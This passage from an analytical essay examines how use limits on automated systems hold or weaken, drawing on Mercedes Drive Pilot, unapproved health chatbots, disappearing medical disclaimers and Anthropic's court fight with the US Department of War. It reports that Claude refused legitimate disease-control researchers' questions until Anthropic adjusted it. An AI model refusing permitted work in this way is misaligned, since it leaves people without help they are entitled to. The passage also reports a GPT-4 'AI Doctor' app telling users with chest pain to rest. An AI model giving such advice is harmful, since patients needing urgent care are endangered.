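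Drive Pilot's ODD was narrow. In Germany, the system at first worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, later raised to 95 km/h. In the United States, it was limited to certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, by Jacobs, reports that buyers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year. A commuter who spent 20 minutes in a suitable traffic jam on each of 230 working days a year would have paid about $33 an hour to look away from the road, excluding the hardware.

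Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class this year, citing weak demand and high production costs. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since admitted that the system came too early and that its narrow operating conditions gave customers too little benefit, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

The company now favours MB.Drive Assist Pro, which handles city junctions, turns and traffic lights, but is only Level 2. Mercedes is therefore making a weaker claim that covers many more roads. Because the driver has to supervise throughout, Mercedes no longer has to show that the car can safely drive itself anywhere. The change is legal and clearly illustrates the incentive. Its safety depends on how well people supervise a car that rarely requires intervention, and that supervision failed in the Tesla crashes.

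The narrow domain was only one reason Mercedes withdrew the system. Jacobs reports that Mercedes had ended its contract with a key sensor's supplier, which later went bankrupt. The old computer wasn't powerful enough for speeds above 95 km/h, and auto motor und sport reports that Mercedes didn't want to put a system it could no longer update into a new car.

Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, in which the car needs no human supervision within its domain. Auto.cz cites company statements that Mercedes hasn't given up on Level 3 and is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h that drivers could use more often and in more kinds of weather. If Mercedes releases that version, it will have widened a narrow claim by providing the extra proof. Burzer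 doesn't expect Level 4 in Mercedes production cars until after 2030.

### Medical answers without a medical claim

Makers of health chatbots can avoid most of the cost of proof by saying that the product isn't medical, because device law depends on intended use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that a model offered for general health information may face only consumer and data-protection rules. Patients may still ask it the same questions they would ask an approved device.

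Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, searched app stores and the web in November 2024 for health products built on language models. They list 16 examples, 11 of them for the general public. None was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. The list is only a selection, and a few of the products, such as one that writes clinical notes, may not have needed approval.

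The main example is Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from a Hong Kong company with an estimated 5 million or more downloads. At various times in 2023 and 2024, it was among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in each of the EU's five largest countries. Users opening it for the first time saw a notice that the app was no substitute for professional medical advice. They could then consult an "AI Doctor", which ran on GPT-4 and offered five characters, each presented as an expert in a different field of medicine. Each message cost two credits.

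Freyer and colleagues tested three conversations, and two physicians judged the replies. In the first, the user reported chest pain that got worse on the stairs. The "cardiologist" told her to rest and book an appointment, although she needed immediate care. In the second, a user with chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight was told he might have jet lag, with no mention of a possible blood clot in the lungs, which can kill. The third user had a gene linked to her sister's fatal cancer and said she wasn't sure she could go on. The app referred her to a health professional but didn't address her state of mind.

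Three conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, Freyer and colleagues chose the app as an extreme case, and GPT-4 is long out of date. But a better model wouldn't change the legal problem. The researchers conclude that the app was a medical device because of its claimed purpose, whatever the notice stated, and that the app stores failed in their legal duty to keep unsafe medical apps off sale. The maker had a large market and no approval to lose, as in the middle column of the table.

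Large developers' models now attach warnings to medical answers far less often than they used to. Sonali Sharma and colleagues put medical questions to successive models from several developers and reported in 2025 that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer had fallen from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to about 1 per cent in 2025. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to about 1 per cent.

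Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused the fall in warnings. Developers may have trained their models towards the answers that users rated highly, and users find repeated warnings tiresome. The models had also become more accurate. A warning may do little for a reader who has seen it many times, so safety has probably declined less than the use of warnings has. Still, these warnings were a limit that cost nothing to keep, and they almost vanished within three years.

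OpenAI then built a product for these users. On 7 January 2026 it announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and fitness apps, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Two days later, McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, wrote that professional use of the model could bring the company under FDA's jurisdiction.

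A person who connects her blood tests is likely to ask what they mean for her, so the invitation to connect them conflicts with the disclaimer. The disclaimer also affects competitors. UpDoc had to get clearance before it could tell patients how much insulin to take under a doctor's plan. A general chatbot may discuss the same dose with the same patient, though its provider hasn't paid for that clearance. If regulators tolerate this for long, a company with a narrow medical product will find it harder to justify paying to make a formal claim.

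### A customer that wanted the limits removed

Governments can press for wider use more forcefully than consumers. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Neither company had to change its models or get a regulator's approval to do this.

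Anthropic kept two limits on the US military's use of Claude, and the dispute that followed is the best-documented test of a written restriction on AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, allowed many uses that ordinary customers were denied, including offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person involved. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

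That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

Anthropic's case was partly about assurance. Its usage policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", a restriction similar to an aircraft's operating limitations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most capable AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital and offered to help with research on their reliability.

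He objected to surveillance for a different reason. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Better test results might resolve his objection to weapons but not this one, because surveillance would do more harm if it worked perfectly.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it didn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or use autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called the department's demand a common-sense request that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

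One practical worry behind this was that the department might have to ask Anthropic for permission during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone them if it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it means no harm, and that decisions about war belong to accountable officials.

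A compromise looks possible if the department really wanted neither use, since the two clauses would then have barely constrained it. The difficulty was who would interpret the words. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the sides may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic's spokesperson complained that legal wording in the department's last offer would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

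### What the refusal cost, and where the case stands

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. He threatened to name the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to compel it to supply Claude under a law meant for essential industries. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

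Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the agreement in dispute. The formula at the start of this section assumes a penalty for a maker that lets its use limits weaken, but here the customer attached a much larger penalty to keeping them.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court blocked the wider measures but noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

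In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority pointed to one agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms. It held that the statute required no hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice.

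The California order gives a milder account of what seem to be the same events. According to the order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive raised a question about one operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that, after the Washington ruling, the government could use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Contractors may have to remove Claude from their work for the department, though Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that they don't have to until a contracting officer directs them in writing.

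Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

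The company has comfortably survived its refusal so far. It says the exclusion has cost it billions in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. A smaller firm that depended on defence contracts could hardly have made the same choice.

### Companies that kept limits at a cost

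Amodei also writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in sales, by the company's own figure, when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision fitted Anthropic's public campaign for export controls, so the company had reputational and policy reasons for it too.

OpenAI gave up an autumn launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and both companies restrict access to their models' strongest cyber functions. In those cases, the developer might have been held responsible for a dramatic and traceable failure, such as an attack on a hospital. The harm from one bad answer about chest pain is much harder to trace.

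Liability is already leading some providers to narrow their terms in Europe. CEE Legal Matters reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were banning high-risk uses in their licences to avoid the duties that come with such uses. Breaching those duties can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so avoiding even a 1 per cent yearly chance of the full fine would be worth €6 million a year.

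Customers may also come to value clear limits. Lawyers interviewed for the same article said that the most advanced buyers were already studying acceptable use policies during negotiations, and that providers might one day advertise how limited or general their intended uses were. But the article raises the possibility that a provider might forbid all but a few valuable clients from using its system to screen job applicants. It was unclear whether the exception would make the whole system high-risk. If it didn't, the provider could publicly claim a narrow intended use while privately selling access for a wider one.

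Insurers have a similar interest in limiting use, since a policy priced for an AI that summarizes leases would lose money if the AI were used to give medical advice. There is little public evidence yet that insurers have held an AI provider to a narrower use.

### What made limits last

These cases are few, and they are well known because something went wrong or a company chose to take a stand, so they can't show how often limits fail. But they suggest that technical and legal barriers work on different people.

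A technical barrier keeps users from ignoring a use limit. Mercedes drivers couldn't switch on Drive Pilot in a town, whereas Tesla's Autopilot could be switched on even on roads that the manual excluded. But the maker can remove the barrier. When refusals got in the way of the disease-control agency's work, Anthropic arranged for the model to answer. That was probably sensible, since the agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but it shows how quickly a provider can loosen a filter for an important customer.

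A legal barrier restrains the maker if somebody enforces it. Mercedes needed an authority's approval to raise Drive Pilot's speed limit. Freyer and colleagues read medical device law as covering the blood-pressure app too, but the app was still downloaded millions of times. Tesla faced only a recommendation for the first six years.

Drive Pilot's limits had both a technical barrier and a law requiring them, and they held for as long as Mercedes sold the product. The disclaimers and OpenAI's and Google's military terms had neither. Anthropic's two restrictions are the exception, because they also have neither but the company has kept them through a very expensive dispute. However, the restrictions are only contractual, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it couldn't have shown an assessor that the department was obeying them.

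The European rules will test whether a legal duty can make providers look for violations of their use limits. From December 2027, a provider whose terms prohibit use in recruitment may have to explain to a regulator why customers still use its system to rank job applicants.
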